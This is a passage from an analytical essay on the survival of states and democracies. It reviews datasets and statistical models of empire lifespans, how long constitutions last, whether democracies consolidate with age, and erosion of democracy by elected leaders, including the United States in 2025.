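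Datasets differ on when an empire begins and ends. Arbesman's data list the Byzantine Empire as lasting 350 years. Ciliberti's data combine it with Rome into one empire that lasted over a thousand years, but list each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. Kemp points out that historians could date the Byzantine Empire's end to its huge losses of territory in the seventh century, the sack of Constantinople in 1204 or the city's final fall in 1453. He and his colleagues used both early and late estimates because of such disputes.

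Early and late estimates don't settle what counts as an ending. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, explains that the dates follow common expert opinion and that experts rarely define when a state ends. The endings in MOROS include full collapses, coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, and Rome's change from republic to empire. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge describes a stricter version, which counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

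The entry rules for MOROS may also make young states look safe. To qualify, a state needed institutions that could function without its ruler's charisma. A young state that broke up when its conqueror died might fail this test. If such states are missing, the hazard rate will seem to rise with age even if it is flat.

Kemp also excluded 30 polities because he couldn't date them reliably or wasn't sure they were states. Two of them, Elam and Venice, are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data. Leaving out long-lived cases makes old states look more fragile than they were. The agreement between MOROS and Seshat is only limited reassurance, because Kemp built MOROS partly from Seshat.

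These problems make the early rise in risk uncertain. But neither Arbesman nor Scheffer and colleagues found that states become safer as they age. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which would imply a falling hazard at great ages, but so small a sample is weak evidence that states become more durable with age.

### Why states might weaken

Wars, droughts and coups bring down many states, but the hazard rate also depends on how well states withstand them. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the 2023 study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that such events are often just triggers and that their effect depends on a society's internal dynamics.

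Suppose that a serious shock strikes every fifty years on average, whatever a state's age. If 5% of shocks destroy a new state and 30% destroy a 200-year-old one, the hazard rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. If the share of fatal shocks is the same at every age, the hazard rate is flat. Ciliberti suggests that experience might not lower that share because an empire's rivals keep adapting too, so the empire has to improve just to stay as safe as before.

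Scheffer and colleagues propose several reasons why states might lose resilience, including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population. Their lifespan data can't show which of these was responsible.

The theory most closely tied to a two-century timescale is structural-demographic theory. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, it attributes political instability to three pressures that build up together: population growth and falling real wages make ordinary people poorer, a growing elite competes for positions, and the government runs out of money. In preindustrial farming societies, the resulting cycles took two to three centuries.

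*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* builds this kind of crisis into a computer simulation. States that start with few people take about 500 years to run out of opportunities for their elites. Their successors start with larger populations and do so in about 200 years. How fast a state declines therefore depends on its starting population, much as a new company's early survival depends on its starting money. Only 30% of the simulated states end in an internal crisis, and neighbours annex the rest. But the largest empires all collapse internally, because few rivals are strong enough to invade them. Because the simulation assumes that elite crises destroy states, it can show that the theory produces realistic lifespans, but not that the theory is true.

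Another possibility is that the cost of running an empire grows until it outweighs the benefits of expansion, a larger version of the senescence that sociologists describe in organizations. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, model an empire's territory x as

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − e^(αt)),

where t is the number of years since the empire's peak, r sets how fast it expands and α is the growth rate of its administrative burden. Before the peak, t is negative, the term in brackets is positive and the empire grows. Afterwards the burden exceeds the gains and the empire shrinks. The model fits the territorial history of fourteen empires. For Britain, the fitted burden grows by about 7% a year. The number of posts in the British Colonial Service rose from roughly 1,000 around 1900 to nearly 18,000 in 1954, or 5–7% a year by the researchers'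 estimate.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Roman and his colleagues removed some sudden losses of territory that they considered quirks of record-keeping. One was Portugal's loss of 90% of its empire between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did declare independence in 1822, so at least some abrupt collapses were real. All fourteen empires in the study had also declined, so it can't show how often a large state carries a growing burden without falling.

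Slow recovery from shocks is a more direct sign of weakness. Some complex systems take longer to recover from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Kemp reports that farming populations in Neolithic Europe and among the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts shortly before a collapse. The Pueblo societies went through crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, an average of 195 years apart. This evidence doesn't depend on the founding dates of states, but it covers only two regions, both with societies already known to have collapsed.

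Shrinking territory is a less reliable warning. Ciliberti estimated each empire's size by counting the modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted more than three centuries typically shrank over the last fifth of their lives, while shorter-lived ones grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they fell. He infers that large empires usually fell to rare outside events, such as invasions or climate crises, but an empire can also lose internal support without losing territory.

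### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions last much less time than empires. Elkins and colleagues counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. About half of constitutions end by age 18, and 19% last more than 50 years. If the hazard were constant and the half-life the same, about 15% would last that long. The risk of ending therefore falls only slightly with age, from an average of about 3.9% a year over the first 18 years to about 3.0% over the next 32.

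The hazard rate declines unevenly, with peaks at around age ten and again at around 35. The first peak comes at about the same age as the one in Ragusa's curve for landmark US laws. Elkins and colleagues see little sign that constitutions start to become secure until they are almost fifty. Too few get past fifty to show what happens next, but great age doesn't guarantee safety, since Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974, after 165 years.

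Differences between regions may account for much of the slight fall in the hazard rate. Constitutions last an average of 12.4 years in Latin America, which has produced almost a third of them, and 10.2 years in Africa, compared with 32 years in Western Europe. Constitutions that reach fifty years are therefore more likely to come from countries where constitutions were durable from the start.

A constitution could still plausibly grow stronger with age. Citizens and officials are more willing to resist a president who breaks the rules if they expect others to join them, and a written text helps them agree on what counts as a violation. Elkins and colleagues expect this agreement to grow as people become familiar with the text. But a constitution's provisions may also become outdated. Germany's 1871 constitution, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

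Elkins and colleagues also tested which features help constitutions last. Constitutions approved by referendum or an elected convention tended to last longer in democracies but not in autocracies, where a vote may confer little legitimacy. Those written while a country was becoming more democratic lasted only marginally longer. Longer and more detailed texts were slightly more durable, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Constitutions also lasted longer if courts could review whether laws complied with them, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it.

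Ease of amendment made one of the largest differences to how long constitutions survived. In the model, a constitution that is easy to amend (one standard deviation above average) has a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one equally far below average. Elkins and colleagues estimated ease from the amendment procedures instead of counting amendments, since the same political pressures can lead to both amendment and replacement. Countries that choose flexible procedures may still differ in other ways, so the procedures may not cause the whole gap.

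### When the text survives but the rules change

A constitution that is easy to amend can remain formally in force while its content changes. In the 1990s, presidents of Brazil and Argentina obtained amendments that let them run for re-election. In Peru and Venezuela, presidents who lacked the legislative support to amend the constitution replaced it with one that extended the presidential term. All four countries loosened a limit on how long a president could serve, but the dataset records the end of a constitution only in Peru and Venezuela.

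Enough amendments can change a constitution as much as replacing it would. Based on the correlations between old and new texts given earlier, this would take about 31 typical rounds of amendments, if each round preserved the same fraction of the previous text.

A constitution can outlast the regime it was written to serve. Chile's military government introduced a constitution in 1980 to formalize its rule, and the document remained in force, with major amendments, after the country returned to democracy. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards while its government remained mostly authoritarian. To find out whether a particular rule, such as a term limit or a right to vote, grows more durable, we would need to date it separately from the document that contains it.

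## Whether long survival protects democracies

Young democracies fall far more often than old ones. *The Fates of Third-Wave Democracies* (2019) counts 91 democracies that emerged between 1974 and 2012, of which 34 broke down, often quickly. Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) looks at all breakdowns recorded by Polity, a project that has scored countries' regimes for every year since the early 1800s. In 73% of them, the country had been democratic for less than 20 years and had an income below $10,000 per person.

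Because so many of these countries were both young and poor, the raw pattern can't show whether age protects a democracy. Political scientists use the term "consolidation" for a lasting fall in a regime's risk of breakdown. If survival itself causes this fall, helping a new democracy through its first twenty years makes it safer afterwards. But the same help postpones the risk without lowering it if old democracies are safe only because they are rich or because the fragile ones have already fallen.

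### Age and income

Adam Przeworski and three co-authors examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 in *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996). They counted a regime as democratic if the opposition had some chance of winning elections and taking office, and found 101 democracies and 40 transitions to dictatorship. Older democracies fell less often, but at a given level of income, a democracy was about equally likely to fall at any age. They concluded that the hazard rate declines because countries develop, and reported the same result in their book *Democracy and Development* (2000).

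Income itself makes a very large difference, as Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, show for the same period.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% |
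| 5,001–7,000 | 234 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Above 7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

With these rates, risk can fall with age even if age itself has no effect. Suppose a country becomes a democracy with an income of $1,500 and grows by 3% a year. After 35 years its income is about $4,200, and its yearly risk has fallen from 5.7% to 1.9%. After 45 years its income is about $5,700 and its risk is 0.9%. Growth has made this one democracy safer, so the fall in risk isn't due to sorting. If its economy had stagnated, it would still face a risk of 5.7% in its forty-fifth year.

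Kapstein and Converse (2012), in *Regression Results to Accompany “Why Democracies Fail”*, tested whether young democracies become less likely to fail as they age. They chose a Weibull model because their raw figures suggested that risk declines with age. Once they controlled for income, economic growth and other conditions, the decline disappeared. The shape parameter, called κ earlier, was between 1.05 and 1.37 in all 20 versions of the model. In 17 of them it was statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value for a flat hazard. In the other three it was significantly higher, which means that risk rises with age.

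Sorting can't have hidden any strengthening in these results, since unmeasured differences between countries push such estimates towards a falling hazard. But the control variables might have hidden some. Most versions of the model hold fixed the strength of the constraints on a country's leader, such as courts and legislatures. If those constraints grow stronger as a democracy ages, the protection they provide will appear in the estimates as an effect of the constraints rather than of age.

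It is also disputed whether income protects democracies. *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* finds that, after accounting for lasting differences between countries, higher income doesn't prevent democracies from breaking down, either in 1960–2000 or in 1875–2000. On this view, income is mostly a sign of some countries' long-standing historical advantages, and old democracies would be safe largely because of sorting.

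### Svolik's split-population model

Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, built sorting into his model by assuming that some democracies are consolidated and will never revert to dictatorship, while the rest are at risk. This applies the cure-fraction idea, which Berkson and Gage introduced in 1952, to regimes.

Let π be the share of democracies that are consolidated, and let R(t) be the fraction of at-risk democracies that survive beyond age t. The survival function for all democracies together is

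S(t) = π + (1 − π)R(t),

which levels off at π instead of falling to zero.

Nobody can directly observe which group a democracy belongs to, so it has to be inferred from the survival record. A democracy that reverted at age 12 must have been at risk, and the probability of that outcome is (1 − π) times the chance that an at-risk democracy ends at age 12. A democracy still standing at age 12 could be consolidated, or at risk but not yet fallen, so the probability of that outcome is π + (1 − π)R(12). Multiplying these probabilities across all democracies gives the probability of the whole record, and the estimates are the values of π and R that maximize it. If many democracies fall early and hardly any fall late, the best fit combines a large consolidated group with a high risk for the rest.

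Svolik also let π and the timing of reversals depend separately on each country's conditions, so a condition can affect whether a democracy is consolidated without affecting how soon an unconsolidated one falls.

A standard model treats every democracy as at risk, so it averages the fragile ones with others that may never fall. If Svolik's assumption is right, this averaging understates the risk to fragile democracies and overstates the risk to consolidated ones.

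Svolik found that democracies were less likely to be consolidated if they were poor, had a presidential system or had emerged from military rule, but these conditions had no clear effect on how soon an at-risk democracy fell. Recessions made at-risk democracies fall sooner but did not affect whether a democracy was consolidated. A poor country's democracy may thus survive for decades only because it has not faced a severe recession.

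In this model, a democracy's age is evidence of which group it belongs to. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a democracy of age t is consolidated is π divided by S(t). Suppose half of all democracies are consolidated and the rest face a constant hazard that gives them a median survival time of 14 years.

| Age | Chance that a surviving democracy is consolidated | Hazard rate for all surviving democracies |
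|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 14 | 67% | 1.7% |
| 28 | 80% | 1.0% |
| 56 | 94% | 0.3% |

The hazard rate falls more than eightfold in 56 years, even though no democracy has changed. We can be more confident that an older democracy is consolidated, but its age does not cause the consolidation.

Svolik's model can't show that democracies never strengthen, because it assumes that each one stays in the same group for life. In a 2015 paper, he instead treated consolidation as something that can happen during a democracy's life. According to Treisman, that paper shows that a democracy's chances of survival improve dramatically after about 20 years.

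The idea of immunity also cannot be checked in a single case. Venezuela's democracy lasted 51 years by one measure before it broke down in 2008. An observer using the example above would have been more than 90% confident in 2007 that it was consolidated. After it fell, the model would classify it as having been at risk all along. Any long-lived democracy that broke down could be reclassified the same way.

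### Democratic capital

The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini proposed an explanation of how democracies actually grow stronger with age in their 2009 article *Democratic Capital*. They treat a country's experience of democracy as a stock that grows in democratic years and shrinks under dictatorship. When the stock is large, citizens value democracy more and are more willing to defend it, so a coup is less likely to succeed.

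Suppose each year of democracy closes 3% of the gap between a country's stock and the maximum, and each year of dictatorship destroys 3% of the existing stock. A country that starts with nothing has 46% of the maximum after 20 years of democracy and 78% after 50. If it then spends 20 years under a dictatorship, it begins its next democracy with 43%. The new regime has an age of zero, but the theory predicts that it will be almost as safe as a 20-year-old democracy in a country with no earlier experience of democracy.

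Persson and Tabellini tested the theory on about 150 countries over 150 years. They measured a country's democratic capital by its history of democracy and by how democratic its neighbours were. Countries with more democratic capital were less likely to lose democracy, and their dictatorships were more likely to fall.

A country's own history is weak evidence for this theory, because a long democratic past may only mean that the country was suited to democracy from the beginning. Treisman also tested whether having democratic neighbours protects a democracy, and found a significant protective effect under three of his five definitions of democracy. Looking at neighbours partly avoids the problem, though they are often alike in wealth, alliances and past rulers.

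Other evidence on past experience is mixed. Kapstein and Converse found that each additional year a country had been democratic over its history lowered the risk of breakdown by about 2%, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. In Treisman's Polity data, each past breakdown multiplied the hazard rate by more than four, but past breakdowns made little difference in two of his other datasets. A country that returns to democracy after a coup may therefore benefit from its earlier experience and still be in more danger than a first-time democracy. The earlier coup may have shown plotters that they can succeed, or it may be a sign that the country is fragile.

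Researchers can also test the supposed mechanism directly by asking whether public support for democracy protects it. Christopher Claassen combined answers to 52 survey questions from 1988 to 2017 and found that a fall in support was followed by a decline in the quality of democracy. When Treisman reran the analysis separately for different kinds of regime, the link held in electoral democracies, the weaker of the two democratic categories, but was close to zero in liberal democracies. Public support may thus help weaker democracies survive, but Treisman found no sign that it explains why the most established ones last.

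### Treisman's models and the United States

Treisman found a larger role for age than Przeworski and his colleagues did. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), the published version of his study, concludes that economic development and long-established democratic institutions are both associated with survival. The detailed estimates here come from the 2021 draft.

The draft fits Weibull models to five definitions of democracy from four datasets, controlling for income, growth, past breakdowns, neighbours and several other conditions. More years of democracy were associated with a lower hazard rate under all five definitions, and the association was statistically significant under four.

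The estimated size of the effect varies too much between datasets to be taken literally. Doubling a country's years of democracy cuts the hazard rate by about 27% in the Freedom House data, by 83% in the Polity data, and by a factor of more than a billion in the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy. This is probably because a Weibull model already contains a term for the passage of time, which rises almost in step with years of democracy. One term can have a huge positive estimated effect and the other a huge negative one, and only the two together describe how risk changes with age.

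Treisman's forecasts suggest that a democracy's age adds only a little to what income and state capacity can predict. He fitted models containing only those two variables to data up to 1999, then used them to predict how many democracies would break down between 2000 and 2018. The models correctly predicted 22 breakdowns in the Polity data. They predicted 24 in the Freedom House data, where there were 22, and 30 in the Lexical Index, where there were 31. They did badly only with the V-Dem data, predicting 19 breakdowns when there were 40. Adding economic growth, years of democracy and other signs of fragility raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, but made the Polity and Lexical Index predictions too high. A model can also predict the total correctly but be wrong about which countries fail.

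Treisman then estimated the hazard rate for the United States, using the latest year in each dataset. The last column shows what each rate would imply if it stayed the same for a century.

| Event | Estimated yearly risk | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls below Polity's threshold for democracy | 0.04% | 4% |
| Stops being a democracy in V-Dem | 0.07% | 7% |
| Loses Freedom House's "free" rating | 0.6% | 45% |
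| Stops being an electoral democracy in the Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 0.002% |

All four estimates are low for a single year, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different events, and a country can lose its "free" rating without becoming a dictatorship.

The starting date also matters. Polity dates American democracy from around 1800, while V-Dem dates it from 1921, after women had won the vote. On V-Dem's dates, the United States in the 1930s was a young democracy in an economic crisis, and Treisman's model puts its yearly risk as high as one in eight. On Polity's dates, the country had already been democratic for more than 130 years.

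Treisman reports that no democracy has failed after more than 52 years, leaving aside foreign occupation. The longest-lived democracy to fail in the Polity data was Greece's, in 1915. In the V-Dem data it was India's, which fell below the threshold for democracy in 2019 after 43 years.

This finding depends on which failures Treisman excludes. He leaves out Germany's invasions in 1940, which ended several established democracies, including those of Norway and the Netherlands. That makes sense in a study of internal weakness, but not in an estimate of how long an arrangement will last. He also excludes Polity's decision to stop classifying the United States as a democracy in 2020, which would have counted as a failure after about 220 years. He argues that the decision was inconsistent with Polity's own rules, and he may be right, but the 52-year record holds only if he is.

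A similar record for income has already been broken. Przeworski and Limongi found no democratic breakdowns above a per capita income of $7,000 in 1985 dollars, or roughly $15,000 in 2011 dollars. Treisman's list of the richest democracies to fail includes Turkey in 2018 at $19,000, Malaysia in 2014 at $22,000 and Hungary in 2018 at $26,000, also in 2011 dollars. At least one dataset classifies each case as a democratic failure.

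A record without failures is weak evidence that the risk is very small unless the record is extremely long. If the true risk is h a year, the chance of seeing no failures in N years of democracy is about e^(−hN). Even with a true risk of 0.5% a year, Przeworski and Limongi would have had about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in their 619 years of rich democracy. To rule out a risk above 0.04% by the same standard, we would need about 7,500 years of observation without a failure, such as 150 old democracies watched for fifty years each. Treisman's main Polity model uses only 3,656 years of observation, from democracies of every age.

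His estimate for the United States therefore rests mainly on extrapolation, not on the observed survival of old, rich democracies. He fitted a curve to breakdowns that mostly happened in younger and poorer countries, then extended it to a country with an income of $55,000 and two centuries of elections. The few old democracies in the data also aren't independent of one another. Most are in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and they have shared alliances and decades of prosperity. Their survival may reflect conditions that could change for all of them at once.

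People who judge current events instead of historical averages give far higher figures. Protect Democracy's *Authoritarian Threat Index* reports that experts see a 19.2% chance of democratic breakdown in the United States within four years. That is about 5% a year, or 130 times Treisman's Polity estimate. The experts may be too alarmed, or may have a milder event in mind, but they can take account of what leaders are doing, which the model mostly can't. Treisman's low figures are for outright breakdown. At a 2023 seminar described in Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, he considered it quite plausible that the quality of American democracy would erode. By September 2025, the experts surveyed for Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* rated the United States closer to a mixed or illiberal democracy than to a full one.

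## Erosion by elected leaders in long-established democracies

Age may protect a democracy from some ways of ending but not others. Army officers can overthrow the government, or an elected leader can weaken courts, journalists and rival parties until elections no longer threaten him. Statisticians call these competing risks because whichever happens first rules out the other. The total hazard rate is the sum of the separate rates.

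Suppose the risk of a coup falls from 3% a year to 0.5% as a democracy ages, while the risk of a takeover by its own leader stays at 1%. The total risk falls from 4% to 1.5%, so older democracies are safer. But takeovers by leaders account for two-thirds of breakdowns among old democracies, compared with a quarter among young ones, and the total can't drop below 1% however old a democracy gets. If coups then stop everywhere, young and old democracies face the same 1% risk. Estimates based on a period of frequent coups can therefore overstate how much age protects democracies today.

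### Coups and takeovers

The finding that democracies become much safer after about twenty years, which Treisman credits to a 2015 paper, applies only to coups. That paper, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (first published online as Svolik 2014), separates breakdowns caused by the military from those caused by incumbents. Its change-point model lets the hazard rate shift at an age not specified in advance. Svolik counts a shift as consolidation only if the drop in risk is large, lasting and statistically significant.

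An invented record shows how the model finds such an age. It has 30 coups in 1,000 years of democracy before age twenty and five in 1,000 years after it. Separate annual hazard rates of 3% and 0.5% make this record about 20,000 times more likely than a single rate of 1.75% does. Repeating the comparison for other ages shows where a break fits best.

Svolik found that new democracies become safer from coups as they age, but not from takeovers by incumbents. According to Good Authority's *The hunt for stable democracy*, the yearly risk of a coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 when a democracy is about two decades old. At those rates, 54% of new democracies would get through their first twenty years without a coup, and 90% of those would get through the next twenty. Coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, such as Egypt and Thailand, while takeovers by incumbents tend to happen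 in new democracies with rich natural resources or presidential constitutions, such as Russia and Venezuela.

Sorting could explain part of the fall in coup risk, and a model that looks for a sudden drop may also find one in a gradual decline. The result for takeovers by elected leaders is more worrying. Democracies clearly differ in how vulnerable they are, and the most vulnerable tend to fail first, so a flat rate would mean that the average democracy's own risk rises slightly with age, as with listed companies. The rate may instead fall a little, but the data may contain too few takeovers to show it, since coups were the main cause of breakdown during the Cold War.

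### Inequality and age since 1995

Many leaders weaken a democracy without ending it. Rau and Stokes, in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, looked for erosion whether or not the democracy survived. Using a method developed by Melis Laebens, they required a decline on at least one measure of how well courts and legislatures restrain the leader, and on at least one measure of how well voters, journalists and civil society do so. The statistical threshold was lenient, but Laebens reviewed each case and removed declines that didn't come from a leader's attempt to gain power. The method identified 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries between 1995 and 2020.

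Income inequality was one of the strongest predictors of erosion. Rau and Stokes measured it with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, if everyone has the same income, to 100, if one person has all of it. In their model, a country as equal as Sweden (26.4) has a 4% chance of being in a spell of erosion in any given year, compared with 8.4% for a country as unequal as the United States (38.4) and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. The link also held within individual countries over time, so it doesn't come only from lasting differences between countries.

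A democracy's age made no detectable difference to its risk of erosion by elected leaders. This result held with few or many control variables, with each case of erosion left out in turn, and with the United States left out.

That result is weaker evidence about hazard rates than it looks, because Rau and Stokes modelled whether a country was eroding in a given year, not whether it began to erode that year. The spells of erosion lasted nine years on average. If 2% of young democracies started eroding each year and eroded for five years, while 1% of old ones started each year and eroded for ten, both groups would spend about 9% of their years eroding. The model would show no effect of age even though the old democracies were half as likely to start. A second analysis used only election years, but 68 elections took place during the 23 spells, so most of those elections did not mark the start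 of a spell either.

We can roughly estimate the hazard rate for new spells of erosion from the totals. About 9% of the 1,922 yearly observations were years of erosion, which leaves some 1,750 in which erosion could have begun. With 23 spells, the rate is about 1.3% a year.

The sample also contains few young democracies. With rare exceptions, it includes only countries that were continuously democratic from 1995 to 2020, so by 2015 almost every democracy in it was at least twenty years old. If age protects against erosion mainly in the first two decades, as it seems to with coups, this study would probably miss the effect. It is better suited to comparing thirty-year-old democracies with hundred-year-old ones.

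The sample entirely excludes democracies that fell to coups, whereas a competing-risks analysis would count them up to the date of the coup. Excluding them probably removes many years in which young democracies weren't eroding, which would make young democracies look more prone to erosion than they are. That bias should have made age look protective, but age still didn't look protective. However, some of the excluded democracies may have been eroding when the coup happened, and leaving those out would have the opposite effect.

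Finally, the study covers a single wave of erosion. In one version of the model, the odds that a country was eroding rose about sixfold per decade, after accounting for inequality and income. Rau and Stokes suspect that leaders copied one another. Hugo Chávez had Venezuela's constitution rewritten in 1999 to increase his powers, and the presidents of Ecuador and Bolivia later did the same. If one influence reached many countries at once, the 22 cases are not independent tests of whether age protects democracies. The study gives good reason to doubt that age protects against erosion as it does against coups, but it does not show that age gives no protection.

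The strength of a democracy's institutions may matter more than their age. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, counts erosion in only three of 36 liberal democracies, which have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as fair elections. By the figures in the same table, erosion occurred in 19 of 61 electoral democracies, where elections are fair but these other protections are weaker. The gap depends on when he classifies each country, since a footnote lists Botswana, South Korea and Serbia as former liberal democracies too. Counting those three as liberal changes the shares that eroded from 8% of liberal and 31% of electoral democracies to 15% and 28%.

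### The United States in 2025

The United States, the most prominent old democracy, has since declined steeply according to V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project in which more than 4,200 experts rate countries. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Democracy Report 2026* that the country had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. V-Dem still classifies it as an electoral democracy.

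The score for how well Congress restrains the president changed the most, falling from 0.86 to 0.61. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most on minor matters. The score for how well the courts restrain the president fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

This decline was unusually fast. Nord and colleagues calculate that Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a similar decline in Hungary, and that Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey each took about a decade. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger fall in a single year. Five of those falls followed military coups, and the sixth came when Tunisia's president seized power.

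The score could fall further. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 score relies on its ratings of the 2024 vote. The V-Dem Institute called the 2026 midterms a critical test for this reason, and the next edition of the data will include its ratings of those elections.

The decline's effect on the survival record of old democracies depends on which event counts as the end. The United States is still a survivor if the end means ceasing to be a democracy, the event covered by Treisman's very low forecast from V-Dem data. But its run ended in 2025 if losing liberal-democratic status counts. Botswana, a democracy for over fifty years, had already lost that status in 2021. The number of liberal democracies worldwide fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025.

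Mauritius is a more direct challenge to the record. V-Dem now classifies it as having fallen just below the threshold for democracy in 2023 and risen back above it after the opposition won the 2024 election. Counted from independence in 1968, its democracy was 55 years old when it fell, so this one small country would exceed the oldest failure in Treisman's record by three years. The case is borderline, because V-Dem's margin of error spans the threshold and because the government postponed elections in the 1970s, which could justify a later starting date.

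### Whether experts can measure erosion

All these findings depend on expert judgment. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, whose criticism Rau and Stokes mention, question whether such ratings can measure trends. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections. Experts who constantly read news about threats to democracy may now rate more harshly, so scores could fall even where leaders behave as before.

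If experts began judging all countries more harshly at the same time, the sixfold rise per decade in Rau and Stokes's model would be the most doubtful result, because it compares different years. Their findings about inequality and age would be less doubtful, since those also compare countries in the same year. But if experts watched old, famous democracies more closely than obscure ones, the extra scrutiny could hide any protection that age provides. Leaving out the United States reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

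Objective measures have a weakness of their own. A leader who intimidates broadcasters and puts loyalists on the courts may keep winning elections without faking votes, and the election results would show nothing unusual. In the American case, the experts also didn't mark every score down sharply. They lowered freedom of association only from 0.94 to 0.91, which suggests they were responding to particular events and not just to a general mood.

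Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators defend the data but think the 2026 report overstates the global decline. In a commentary printed with it, they note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score in 2025, and that the average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372. This fits Treisman's earlier view that alarm about a global slide into autocracy was exaggerated. But the four agree that the fall in the American score was real and the largest in the country's history. They also note that the cut-offs between V-Dem's categories are arbitrary, so the fall of 0.18 points is more informative than the loss of the "liberal" label.

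### How erosion ends

Estimates of how often eroding democracies break down vary widely. Nord and colleagues list 28 countries that were democracies when their current decline began, and 15 of them have already become autocracies. Of the other 13, eight joined the list only in the past two years. Kaufman finds that half of 24 eroding democracies became autocracies. Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in *How Democracies Prevail* (2021) that, since 1900, only about one in five democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun.

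Yet Nord and colleagues also report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave. The figures are compatible because they cover different cases. A list of continuing declines leaves out countries that have already reversed theirs, as well as those, such as Russia and Turkey, where autocracy is now established. The 70% figure includes declines in countries that were never democracies, and reversals that came only after democracy broke down, as in Bolivia, where it collapsed in 2019 and returned in 2021.

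Boese and colleagues divide resilience into two stages: avoiding erosion and surviving it once it starts. Age could matter at one stage and not the other. Suppose democracies of every age have a 1.3% chance of starting to erode each year, but erosion ends in breakdown 60% of the time in young democracies and 20% of the time in old ones. The annual risk of breakdown through erosion would then be about 0.8% for young democracies and 0.3% for old ones, even though both start eroding equally often.

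Research by Croissant and Lott, cited by Kaufman, suggests that eroding democracies survive more often if they have more accumulated democratic experience, a concept similar to Persson and Tabellini's democratic capital. But democracy broke down in Venezuela despite long experience, and by V-Dem's classification it did in India too. Kaufman describes both, along with Zambia, as democracies that had lasted half a century or more, although Zambia was a one-party state for nearly two decades of that.

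Kaufman argues that democracies survive mainly because courts and legislatures block the leader. He compares 22 countries where democracy eroded with 13 where leaders of doubtful democratic commitment took office but didn't cause sustained erosion. The ruling party won at least half the seats in the legislature in 20 of the 22 countries, but in only three of the 13. Leaders with majorities could change laws, reshape courts and sometimes rewrite the constitution. The comparison doesn't prove that majorities cause erosion, because a very popular leader may find it easier both to win seats and to attack opponents.

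Kaufman's argument, if correct, helps explain why age protects democracies better against coups than against their own leaders. Soldiers who stage a coup have to break the rules openly, and those rules may gain support with time. An elected leader can use the rules instead. How far a legislature restrains him depends partly on who won the last election, and a long tradition of oversight has little effect if a disciplined majority chooses not to exercise it.

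The role of courts is harder to assess because researchers count weakening the courts as part of erosion, so a fall in judicial independence can't also explain it. On V-Dem's four-point scale, average judicial independence fell from 2.1 to about 0.8 in the countries that became autocracies, and from 2.6 to 1.8 in those that eroded but stayed democratic. The starting levels are better evidence, and they differ only modestly. Kaufman also cites work by Boese and colleagues in which judicial independence predicted survival even after they controlled for a democracy's age and wealth.

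Voting out a leader who has eroded democracy often doesn't restore it to its earlier level. Of the 12 countries in Kaufman's table where such leaders had left office, only four had regained their earlier liberal democracy score by 2024. The table in this section shows the four of those 12 countries with the highest starting scores.

| Country | Before erosion | Year the leader left | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
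| United States | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Poland | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| South Korea | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Brazil | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Most reversals happen around the end of the first electoral cycle after the decline begins, according to Nord and colleagues. The chance of recovery therefore seems to fall the longer erosion lasts. Sorting may explain some of this, since voters remove the weakest of these leaders first. Poland shows that entrenchment also plays a part. The Law and Justice party lost power in 2023 after eight years in government, but its appointees on the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that oversees judges were still able to block the new government's attempts to undo its changes.

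## Why some dictatorships last and then fall

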